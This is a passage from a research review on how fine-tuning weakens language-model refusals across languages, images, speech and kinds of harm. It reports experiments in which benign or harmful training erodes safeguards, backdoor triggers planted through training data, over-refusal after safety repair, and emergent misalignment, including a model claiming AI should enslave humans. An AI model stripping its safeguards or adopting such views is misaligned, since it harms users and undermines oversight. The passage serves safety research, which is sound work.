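The replacement weights did about as much damage as the originals in three languages and somewhat less in Chinese and Arabic. The replacement set was roughly twice as large because the new lists for the five languages were almost identical, so the weights common to all five made up close to the full 20%. Fine-tuning can evidently produce much the same result through different weights. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), harmful behaviour returned even when the weights stayed close to their original values, so limiting how far they can move does not solve the problem either.

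Li, Su and colleagues note that some researchers have reported that freezing weights does preserve safety. The results may differ partly because the choice of weights to freeze depends on the method and dataset used.

### Models adapted to a new language

Developers often fine-tune a model to improve its performance in another language. Poppi and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that volunteers had adapted to Turkish. It was still safe, with violation rates of 2.9% in Turkish and 0.9% in English. When the researchers copied in the common core they had found in the original Llama-3.1, the rates rose to 19.4% and 25.7%, although they had not used Turkish to find those weights. The safeguard had therefore survived the adaptation, and the same weights could still weaken it.

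That was a single model, and adaptation sometimes weakens safeguards. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training on benign data in new or artificial languages had this effect.

### Benign fine-tuning in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, ran a much larger experiment with harmless data. They translated 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers from English into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog, then fine-tuned six small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families in one language at a time. They tested each model on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers corrected the translated requests, and a judge model assessed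 the answers after they were translated back into English.

The table gives their results for Gemma-3-1B, the model that changed most, at two training strengths.

| Training language and strength | Violations in English | Violations in the training language | Transfer ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, lighter | 30.2% → 44.1% | same | – |
| English, stronger | 30.2% → 65.5% | same | – |
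| Portuguese, lighter | 30.2% → 36.8% | 17.7% → 42.5% | 0.27 |
| Portuguese, stronger | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% | 0.98 |
| Hindi, lighter | 30.2% → 44.8% | 16.6% → 43.3% | 0.55 |
| Hindi, stronger | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% | 1.83 |

About a quarter of the effect carried over to English after lighter training in Portuguese, and nearly all of it did after stronger training. Someone who tested only one strength could have concluded either that the safeguards were largely separate or that they were fully shared. Stronger training in Hindi or Portuguese also weakened English refusals more than stronger training in English did.

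Other models behaved differently. In Llama-3.2-1B, stronger training in Hindi raised violations in English from 34.5% to 50.5% but lowered them in Hindi from 23.0% to 13.7%. Qwen3-0.6B had fewer violations in both languages, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect the training damaged the model generally.

Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese. Training in English hardly changed its responses to harmful requests in English, and training in other languages generally made it comply with fewer of those English requests. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem or even concluded that the model had become safer.

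Ability scores would not have shown the rise in violations either. Scores on a shortened version of MMLU rose along with violations in Gemma-3-1B but fell as violations rose in Llama-3.2-1B. The amount of online text in each training language was a somewhat better predictor. In those two models, violations in the training language rose more, in relative terms, when that language had more text online. The link was not statistically significant in the other four models.

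### An effect outside the training language

Hawkins and colleagues tested models only in English or in the language used for fine-tuning. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested more combinations of training and test languages. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, with no detectable change in English.

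Removing the Korean examples made no difference, as the Korean rate still rose by 13.2 points. Training on English alone raised the Korean rate by 8.0 points and the English rate by about 0.4. The transfer ratio is not meaningful here because its denominator, the rise in English, is close to zero. The rate also rose by 8 to 12 points in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, none of which was in the training data.

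Part of the measured rise came from the classifier. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them, found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 for the classifier. One of the researchers, who read smaller samples, detected no clear rise. The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the classifier flagged also rose by 5.5 points after the model was trained. A second model, Granite 4.1 3B, had a larger measured rise in Korean, from 19.2% to 40.3%, but only two of four readers detected it.

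An error of this size could account for many of the smaller differences between languages, but not for the 43-point rise in Portuguese that Hawkins and colleagues measured in Gemma-3-1B.

The refusal rates show a different pattern from the harmful answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests, so we can calculate how far the refusal threshold c moved in each language. A positive shift means the model refused less readily.

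| Test language | Harmful answers, change in points | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.9 | 71.1% → 65.8% | 9.6% → 6.4% | +0.18 |
| Korean | +12.7 | 59.8% → 49.5% | 7.6% → 5.6% | +0.21 |
| Chinese | +4.4 | 66.3% → 58.2% | 8.8% → 5.3% | +0.24 |
| Swahili (not in training) | +0.3 | 50.9% → 41.6% | 7.6% → 3.5% | +0.31 |

The threshold moved in the same direction and by broadly similar amounts in all four languages, including Swahili. d′, which measures how well refusals separated harmful from harmless requests, changed by no more than 0.15 in any of them. A shared refusal step would produce this pattern. Differences between languages appear mainly in what the model wrote when it did not refuse. In English, most of the additional answers were apparently harmless, while in Korean many were not.

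The calculation is rough because refusals of harmless requests were measured on about 250 prompts per language, so a few answers can move the threshold noticeably, and because the classifier was unreliable in Swahili. But it shows that harmful answers can rise more in some languages than in others without refusal weakening more in those languages.

### Larger models

There is less evidence on larger models. Hawkins and colleagues ran a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using lighter training in English and Hindi. As in the small models, violations in English rose in Llama and fell in Qwen, and the size of the change depended on the training language.

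Li, Song and colleagues tested models up to Qwen3-32B, in which the layers that mattered for safety were again only partly the same across languages. They also ranked multilingual training examples by how closely the model's internal states resembled those for unsafe answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on the lowest-ranked fifth produced 59% fewer harmful answers, on average, than fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. This shows that the choice of data matters at this size, but not how much safety the model lost, because the comparison isn't with the original model.

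Model size may also affect transfer between languages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that in three small models, hidden triggers planted through training data in one language never worked in another. Earlier work had found strong transfer in larger models. This may be because larger models represent different languages more similarly.

### Why harmful data spreads more evenly

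One explanation is the content of the training data. Each harmful example trains the model to comply with a request it would have refused. If the languages share a refusal mechanism, this training acts against it directly, so the language of the examples matters little. Benign data contain no harmful requests, so any effect on refusal comes indirectly, from other changes the training makes to the model.

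Fine-tuning on unfamiliar data appears to change a model more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on harmless questions with either human-written answers or the model's own. Training on its own answers damaged its safety far less. A translated dataset may be more unfamiliar to a model in some languages than in others, which could explain why the same 1,000 examples had different effects across languages. The size of the change to the weights does not by itself explain the damage. When Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning update with random changes of the same size, harmful answers in Korean did not increase.

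Weak safeguards in some languages are a less convincing explanation. Before training, Korean had the lowest rate of harmful answers of the four languages in the table above, yet it had the largest rise.

The contrast may also partly reflect how strong the training was. Harmful fine-tuning raised violation rates to 40% or more in every language in the Qwen-2 table, which may have inflated the transfer ratios. Benign fine-tuning usually had smaller effects. The Portuguese results for Gemma-3-1B show how much the strength of training can matter. The experiments also used different models, test questions and judges. A fair comparison would train the same model on both kinds of data, adjust the strength until violations in the training language rose equally, and then measure the other languages.

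## Fine-tuning in one modality and testing in others

Requests in English and Thai both reach the backbone as text, but images and speech first pass through an encoder and a projector, so training on one modality could leave refusals in another unchanged. Developers inadvertently test this whenever they build a vision-language model by late fusion, because they take a language model that already refuses harmful text and fine-tune it on images.

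### Adding vision to a language model

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three vision-language models with their original backbones. They asked 40 questions on prohibited subjects, alone and combined with prompts designed to get around safeguards, and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. Each vision-language model gave harmful answers more often than its backbone. But the vision-language models always received an image as well, even if only a blank white one, and a blank image can change how readily a model refuses without any further training. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of visual training from that of attaching an image.

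In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) adapted LLaMA-2 Chat 7B to handle images and also tested it with text alone. They used automatic filters to remove harmful text and images from the training data, then trained the projector, and then the projector and backbone together, keeping the encoder frozen. Violations on text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The model's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other text skills stayed at 51.4%, so it had not simply become worse at handling text. With a second backbone, Vicuna v1.5 7B, violations rose from 11.6% to 58.7%.

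Visual training data also contain text, since the pictures come with questions and answers. The loss of safeguards might therefore come from practice in answering every question, and training on the same questions and answers without the pictures might weaken safeguards to a similar degree. Lee and colleagues did not include that text-only control.

After adaptation, the LLaMA-2 model gave harmful answers to 96.2% of requests in tests that use images. The original model did not accept images, so there is no earlier rate from which to calculate a transfer ratio. The image tests also contain different requests, and in some of them the harmful words appear only inside the picture, so the gap between 54.4% and 96.2% does not isolate the effect of modality.

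The text results do allow an estimate of how refusal changed, because Lee and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Those counts make it possible to calculate the separation measure d′ and the refusal threshold c.

| Backbone | Harmful answers, before → after | Harmless questions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | 10.4% → 54.4% | 68.0% → 19.6% | 0.79 → 0.75 | −0.86 → 0.48 |
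| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 11.6% → 58.7% | 27.3% → 25.3% | 1.80 → 0.45 | −0.30 → 0.44 |

The original LLaMA-2 refused so many harmless questions that its refusals already did little to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Visual training mainly made it more likely to answer requests of both kinds. After visual training, Vicuna refused about as many harmless questions as before but far fewer harmful requests, so its refusals separated the two much less well. Similar rises in violations can therefore reflect different kinds of damage. These estimates are rough because the harmful and harmless requests come from different test sets and the calculation counts every answer that is not harmful as a refusal.

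Lee and colleagues also looked for the source of the loss inside the backbone. Earlier research on text models had linked layers 6 to 14 to refusing harmful requests. In a separate comparison, a fully fine-tuned LLaMA-2 had a violation rate of 58.6% on text, and freezing those layers during visual training reduced it to 41.3%. Freezing the layers before or after them did not help. Changes to the middle layers therefore account for some of the damage, but even with those layers frozen, the rate was about four times that of the original model.

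The same measure reduced violations on images only from 97.3% to 91.5%. Preserving a safeguard learned from text protects against harmful images only if the images activate it, and in this model they apparently activated it weakly.

### Restoring refusal after visual training

Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of repair. One was supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe examples with images, which they either mixed into the visual training or added afterwards. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. One version of DPO used text-only pairs and another used pairs with images. They count DPO as reinforcement learning from human feedback, although it learns directly from the pairs and needs no separate reward model.

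The main experiment fine-tuned LLaMA-2 but applied DPO to Tulu-2, because LLaMA-2 had already received reinforcement learning. Another experiment tried both repairs on Vicuna, which gives a fairer comparison of the two. The last column shows average accuracy on three tests of image understanding.

| Repair (Vicuna) | Violations, text | Violations, images | Harmless text refused | Image understanding |
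|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Fine-tuning, mixed in | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuning, afterwards | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| DPO, text only | 47.7% | 89.9% | 29.5% | 59.2% |
| DPO, with images | 33.9% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning afterwards nearly eliminated violations in both modalities, but the model refused almost all harmless questions in the over-refusal test and lost about a third of its accuracy on images. DPO with images left more violations but did less damage. Neither repair is clearly better, since both reduced violations partly by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds.

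The mixed version is more informative about whether text and images share a safeguard. Violations fell by 89 percentage points on images but by 8 on text, a transfer ratio of 0.09. The ratio for LLaMA-2 was 0.10. If the training had strengthened a refusal mechanism common to both, text violations should have fallen much further.

The model may instead have learned to refuse particular kinds of picture. In LLaMA-2, the violation rate fell to 0.4% or less on two of the image tests but only to 39.5% on the third, where the harm comes from combining a harmless picture with harmless text. Visual training was also weakening refusal of text, which may have cancelled part of the benefit.

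It is harder to say how far text-only DPO carried over to images, because the answer depends on the measure. The transfer ratio was 0.67 for Vicuna and 0.19 for Tulu-2 in percentage points, but 3.2 and 0.8 in log odds. The measures disagree because the models' violation rates on images started at 97.3% and 95.4%, and near 100% a small drop in percentage points is a large change in log odds. After DPO, both models still gave harmful answers to about nine in ten image requests.

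Over-refusal can also depend on modality. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested harmless instructions on a model fine-tuned on VLGuard. The model refused nearly half of them when they came with a blank white image, and significantly fewer as text alone. Its new caution therefore depended partly on whether an image was present. Some models already refuse more often with a blank image, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

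### The same questions as text or as speech

Roh and colleagues ran the control for audio that the work on vision lacks, fine-tuning models on the same harmless content as speech or as text. They used factual questions recorded by speakers from 11 English accent regions and selected those whose wording was closest to harmful requests. They then trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on either the recordings or the transcripts, for the same number of steps. They excluded Kimi-Audio from this comparison because its public training code does not accept text alone.

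The encoders stayed frozen, so only the backbone changed. To measure refusal, the researchers converted 520 harmful requests to synthetic speech and used a classifier to label the answers. The table gives violation rates after training on the closest quarter of the questions.

| Model | Before | After training on text | After training on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
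| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 1 of the 520 spoken requests before training, 49 after training on speech and 85 after training on text. Training on text alone therefore weakened its refusal of spoken requests more than training on speech did. One would not expect this if the model refused spoken requests through a mechanism it used only for speech.

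In Audio Flamingo 3, training on text also affected responses to speech, but it reduced harmful answers from 40 to 11, whereas training on speech raised them to 105.

These results do not give a transfer ratio, because Roh and colleagues tested the models only on spoken harmful requests. For training on text, the ratio's denominator would be the change in text violations, which they did not measure. Audio Flamingo 3 may have become more cautious with text as well, or less. Dividing the effect of text training by the effect of speech training gives 1.75 for Qwen2.5-Omni and −0.45 for Audio Flamingo 3, but these figures compare two kinds of training on spoken requests and do not measure how far the effect of either one spread.

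The size of the effect also varied with the amount of training data. After training on a quarter, half and three-quarters of the recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni had violation rates of 9.42%, 12.50% and 2.69%, and Audio Flamingo 3 had rates of 20.19%, 14.23% and 32.12%. The study reports only one figure for each condition, so it is unclear how much of this variation would remain if the researchers repeated the training. On average, text training still did more damage than speech training in Qwen2.5-Omni. In Audio Flamingo 3, text training consistently reduced violations on these 520 requests.

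Training on speech does not always weaken Audio Flamingo 3's refusals, and the effect also depends on which recordings are used. When Roh and colleagues selected recordings by how they sounded instead of what was said in them, training lowered violations to 2.88%.

An exploratory test on Kimi-Audio suggests the same. Training on one selection of clean recordings raised violations from 4.62% to 87.12%. With the same words but added traffic noise, the rate after training was 18.46%, and with café noise it was 0.96%. Violation rates can therefore differ as much between two kinds of sound as between sound and text.

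### Projector design and the refusal signal

Roh and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two models to their projectors. In their account, the compression in Audio Flamingo 3 places speech in a narrow region of the backbone's input space, far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Refusals of spoken requests are fragile in that region, so training on speech weakens them, while training on text acts on a different region and leaves them intact. Qwen2.5-Omni does not compress sound in this way, so speech and text overlap. Training on either weakens the same refusals, and text does more damage because the model learned to refuse through text.

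One weakness of this explanation is that it uses the same fact, that both models learned to refuse mainly through text, to explain why text training was harmless in Audio Flamingo 3 and especially harmful in Qwen2.5-Omni. A large distance between speech and text could explain text training having no effect on spoken requests, but in Audio Flamingo 3 text training cut violations by almost three-quarters. Two models are also too few to isolate the projector's effect, since they differ in their earlier training and in how the researchers fine-tuned them.

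Giving Qwen2.5-Omni harmful text requests after text training would directly test whether the training damages it by disturbing refusals learned from text. If it does, violations on text should rise too, probably by at least as much as violations on speech.

Roh and colleagues also measured how strongly each model's internal state pointed along its refusal direction at the end of a request. In both original models, this measure rose sharply in layers 20 to 26 of the backbone's 28 layers. The table gives approximate values at layer 26 after training on a quarter of the data. The scales differ between models, so only values in the same row are comparable.

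| Model | Original | After training on text | After training on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 186 | close to the original | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 310 | 42 | 37 |

The signal in Audio Flamingo 3 matches the model's behaviour. The signal fell sharply after training on speech, which raised violations, but remained largely intact after training on text, which lowered them. With three-quarters of the recordings, the signal fell further, to about 8, and violations rose to 32.12%.

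The match is poorer in Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues describe the suppression as deeper after text training, and the signal nearly disappeared with half of the transcripts. But in the condition shown in the table, the signal was slightly lower after speech training, even though violations were higher after text training.

The Qwen2.5-Omni direction is also less reliable, because it depends on the only request the model answered. Anything unusual about that request, such as its topic or wording, becomes part of the "refusal" direction. A fall in the signal could reflect a change in how the model represents those features. The Audio Flamingo 3 direction is more reliable because it uses 480 refused requests and 40 answered ones.

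Even there, the signal only loosely tracks behaviour. After training on speech, it fell by about four-fifths, but the model still avoided giving harmful answers to about four-fifths of the requests. The researchers did not add the lost signal back to see whether refusals returned, so the evidence shows that a change in the late layers accompanies the loss of refusal, but not that it causes the loss.

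### Training on images and testing on text

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with questions and racially biased answers. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to this training, 250 with an image and 150 as text alone. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no problem) to 100 (most severe).

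The test questions were ordinary, so the scores measure emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after training on one narrow kind of bad data. They do not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. A model could start giving prejudiced answers to ordinary questions and still refuse to help make a weapon.

The researchers trained the model using adapters, which are small sets of added weights. An adapter's rank determines how many weights it has, so a higher rank allows more complex changes to the model. The table gives results for two of the six ranks they tried.

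| Adapter rank | Score on image questions | Score on text questions | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 | 0.58 |

The ratios are accurate only if the original model would have scored close to zero in both tests. It scored 1.37 on image questions, and subtracting that score changes the ratios by no more than about 0.01. Almost none of the effect carried over to text at rank 8, but more than half did at rank 128.

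Transfer between languages in Gemma-3-1B depended on training strength in the same way, so testing only one adapter rank could be just as misleading.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. A small adapter may learn a change that applies only when an image is present, while a larger one also alters parts of the backbone that handle text. Alternatively, both adapters may push text and image answers in the same direction, but text answers may need a stronger push before they visibly change. In the second case, the mechanism would be shared at both ranks and the low ratio would be misleading. Measuring the model's internal states on text at rank 8 could help distinguish the two, because a push too small to change the answers should still be detectable there.

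Gulati and Raval analysed the fine-tuned model's internal states and found that ten directions captured about 60% to 70% of the variation in those states during misaligned answers. They did not report whether the directions were the same for text and image questions, so the finding does not help to decide whether misalignment in the two modalities comes from a shared mechanism or separate ones.

The design also makes the exact ratios uncertain. For each question, the researchers sampled three answers and kept the worst score. This inflates both scores, but it inflates the lower one more in relative terms. Suppose that every answer scores either 0 or 100 and that the three attempts are independent. If p is the chance of a bad answer on one attempt, the average worst score is:

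$$100 \times \left(1 - (1-p)^3\right)$$

A score of 70.71 then corresponds to a bad answer on about 34% of attempts, and 41.19 to about 16%, so the transfer ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.48. This is only an illustration, because real scores are not all-or-nothing, but it shows that the scoring method can change the ratio by about 0.1. Gulati and Raval report that average scores rose with rank in the same way as worst scores, so the broad trend does not depend on the scoring method.

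The image and text questions differ in content as well as modality, and the judge is instructed to treat misdescribing an image as a possible sign of misalignment. In one example, the fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the judge scored the answer 95. Text questions cannot produce this kind of error, so part of the gap may reflect damaged vision. The adapters changed the vision layers as well as the backbone. Any harm done in the vision layers would raise the image score but could not affect text questions, which never pass through them.

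One number in the study may be wrong. The paper gives 39.12, with a margin of error of 1.51, for both the rank-8 adapter and a different experiment in which only 10% of the training data were harmful. Two experiments are unlikely to match so exactly. If the rank-8 image score is wrong, the ratio of 0.03 would change, but it would stay low as long as the true score was well above the baseline, because the text score was only 1.19.

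All of these results come from one small model. The difference between 0.03 and 0.58 is probably too large for scoring problems alone to explain, but it is still unknown whether other models have a similar transition and at what training strength it would occur.

### Harmful text training tested on images

Few studies, if any, have fine-tuned a vision-language model on harmful text alone and then tested it on harmful images. That experiment would be the most direct way to find out whether removing a safeguard through text also removes it for images. The answer matters in practice because harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful images.

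The nearest comparison involves training meant to improve safety. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, fine-tuned four vision-language models on neutral questions and answers about 700 computer-generated images with a threatening atmosphere. The examples contained no instructions to refuse, but average violation rates on three image-based tests fell from 39–69% to 14–24%.

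The researchers then compared this method with training on text-only safety data and with a mixture of the two. Training on images alone gave the lowest violation rates in all four models, 4 to 7 percentage points lower than the mixture. They concluded that safety learned in one modality does not transfer to another.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the text and image data differed in content as well as modality. The text data contained explicit refusals, while the image data contained neutral descriptions. Measuring transfer would also have required testing the models on harmful text, to show whether the text training worked on text.

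Yang and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen and updated only the language model backbone, whether they trained on text or on images. The difference between the two results must therefore come from what the backbone learned. They attribute the weaker result of text training to the visual pathway being left unchanged, but image training left it unchanged too.

Existing evidence supports different predictions about whether fine-tuning on harmful text would weaken refusal of harmful images, which has not been tested. In Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuning on harmless text was enough to weaken refusal of harmful speech, so harmful text might well weaken refusal of images in a model that represents text and images similarly. In Audio Flamingo 3, however, text training strengthened refusal in another modality. That result may not apply to harmful text, because the training data were harmless, and in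 text models the effects of harmful data have spread more evenly between languages than those of harmless data.

A proper test would use the same harmful requests in text and image form, train one copy of a model on each version, and test both copies on both modalities before and after training. It would need to repeat this at several training strengths, because results from a single adapter rank would have been misleading for Gemma 3 4B. It would also need harmless requests in both forms, to distinguish a shift in the model's refusal threshold from a change in d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

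Researchers would also need a model that refuses most harmful image requests to begin with. The adapted LLaMA-2 model already gave harmful answers to 96.2% of image requests, so further training could raise the rate by less than four points, however much of the safeguard it removed. Qwen3-VL-8B started at an average of 38.77% in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which leaves room for a rise but is high enough to limit the ratio if violations on text start near zero.

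## Fine-tuning on one kind of harm and testing on others

A model might treat requests for racist jokes and malware differently even when both are written in English, because it could have learned to refuse each kind of harm separately. Researchers have tested this mostly with text, and they measure two outcomes. Some count how many harmful requests a model stops refusing. Others ask it harmless questions and count how often it volunteers something harmful, which is the usual test for emergent misalignment.

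### From insecure code to broad misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then asked eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

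Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers, since giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies malice.

They also tested a model fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with those requests but did not show the same broad misalignment on harmless questions. The model trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, even though it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Loss of refusals and broad misalignment can therefore occur largely independently, so the spread of emergent misalignment is only indirect evidence about whether different kinds of harm share a refusal mechanism.

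Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse, also became misaligned after training on insecure code, so the loss of refusal training cannot fully explain the misalignment. The researchers had to embed the questions in a coding task to get usable answers from these models, which makes the exact rates of misalignment uncertain.

### How evenly the harm spreads

The subject of the bad training data seems to matter little. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that wrong advice in eight subjects, from health and law to car maintenance, caused similar degrees of misalignment. But the resulting harm is uneven. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour separately. They excluded test questions from the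 same subject area as the training data.

They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here r is the rate of the behaviour. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, as does a rise from 0% to 50%. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

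| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Dangerous content | CBRN | Refusal rate, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.176 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.275 | 0.080 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | 0.083 | 0.035 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.000 | +0.9 |
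| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself caused the shifts. CBRN answers changed little in every model. Deception scores look large partly because deception rates were already 46% to 70% before training. For Gemma-4-31B, a score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

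Refusal rates changed much less than harmful behaviour. Ministral gave far more harmful answers to dangerous requests but refused only slightly less often overall, so most of the new harmful answers probably replaced harmless ones rather than refusals. However, the refusal rate combines all requests, and refusals of dangerous requests could have fallen more.

Ministral also lost 6.7 points on general ability tests, so part of its score may reflect this loss of ability. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters reached only some of the components that pass information between words, which may be why training hardly affected the model. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

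Misalignment rates also depend heavily on the test questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance but 20% on the selected questions. It also found no emergent misalignment in some models. The original eight questions can also miss harm. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions but a discrimination score of 0.18.

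Some of the unevenness was there before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal state on each question to partly predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be.

### Task and subject area

Most of these tests vary the topic of a question but not the task the user wants done. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied both, combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations at a time and tested them on all 12.

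OLMo-3-7B's average rate of misaligned answers across the 12 tests varied little with the subject of the training data but widely with the task.

| Training data | Average misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 46.1% |
| Sport | 45.5% |
| Finance | 47.9% |
| Tutoring | 62.7% |
| Advice | 52.3% |
| Critique | 46.7% |
| Summaries | 24.2% |

Transfer was usually strongest when the training and test tasks matched. In one example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B was trained by distillation, which means it learned to match the word probabilities of another model, in this case one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The distilled model gave misaligned answers to 85.8% of requests for medical advice. The rate was 63.5% for financial advice, where only the subject differed, and 18.0% for medical summaries, where only the task differed.

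The pattern has exceptions. A Qwen3-14B student whose teacher had learned harmful medical tutoring gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of medical advice requests but only 45.2% of financial tutoring requests. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment transfers strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both tell the user directly what to do.

Tasks also differ in how much opportunity they give for harmful output. A model can easily give dangerous advice, but its summaries have to follow the supplied text. Low rates of harmful output on summaries may therefore reflect the task as well as weak transfer.

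To control for this, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences with controlled similarity between tasks and between subjects. They taught it an arbitrary alternative answer as a stand-in for harmful answers. Training on one task in one subject area made the alternative 84 to 93 percentage points more common on that task in all five subject areas, including one almost unrelated to the training data. On other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points. Since nothing in this experiment was harmful, the pattern may reflect how fine-tuning generalises in any setting, not how models represent harm.

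The effects of realignment, meaning further training on good answers, carried over more evenly. Training on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it. Distillation from the original, aligned model also cut average misalignment rates from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3-14B. Askin and colleagues suggest that realignment may be easier because the models had already received extensive safety training.

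### The effect of response length

The speed and duration of a model's recovery are less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to remove most of it, with the model then remaining aligned even after further training on risky advice.

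The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. The model could still be realigned, but risky advice could then misalign it again. The researchers did not establish why length mattered. Longer answers may change the model more per example because they contain more text to learn from.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of misalignment. Earlier work had reported that the adapter's weights suddenly began changing in a different direction around the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues found such a turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases. The weights fluctuated similarly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

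The critique uses one model and mainly one dataset, although training on bad medical advice gave similar results. It does not undermine the central claim, since Rao and colleagues induced misalignment themselves and Domingues and colleagues found it in most of their models after controlling for the prompts. It does weaken the claims that a few good examples reliably reverse misalignment and that an abrupt internal change marks its onset.

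The broad realignment that Askin and colleagues found does not directly contradict this, because they trained on 4,100 good examples, not 40. But low misalignment right after such training does not show that the recovery would survive further training on harmful data. Repeating their experiment with answers of equal length would show whether length contributed to the realignment.

Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that a model can produce harmful content without being asked while still refusing harmful requests.

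### Removing refusal in one category

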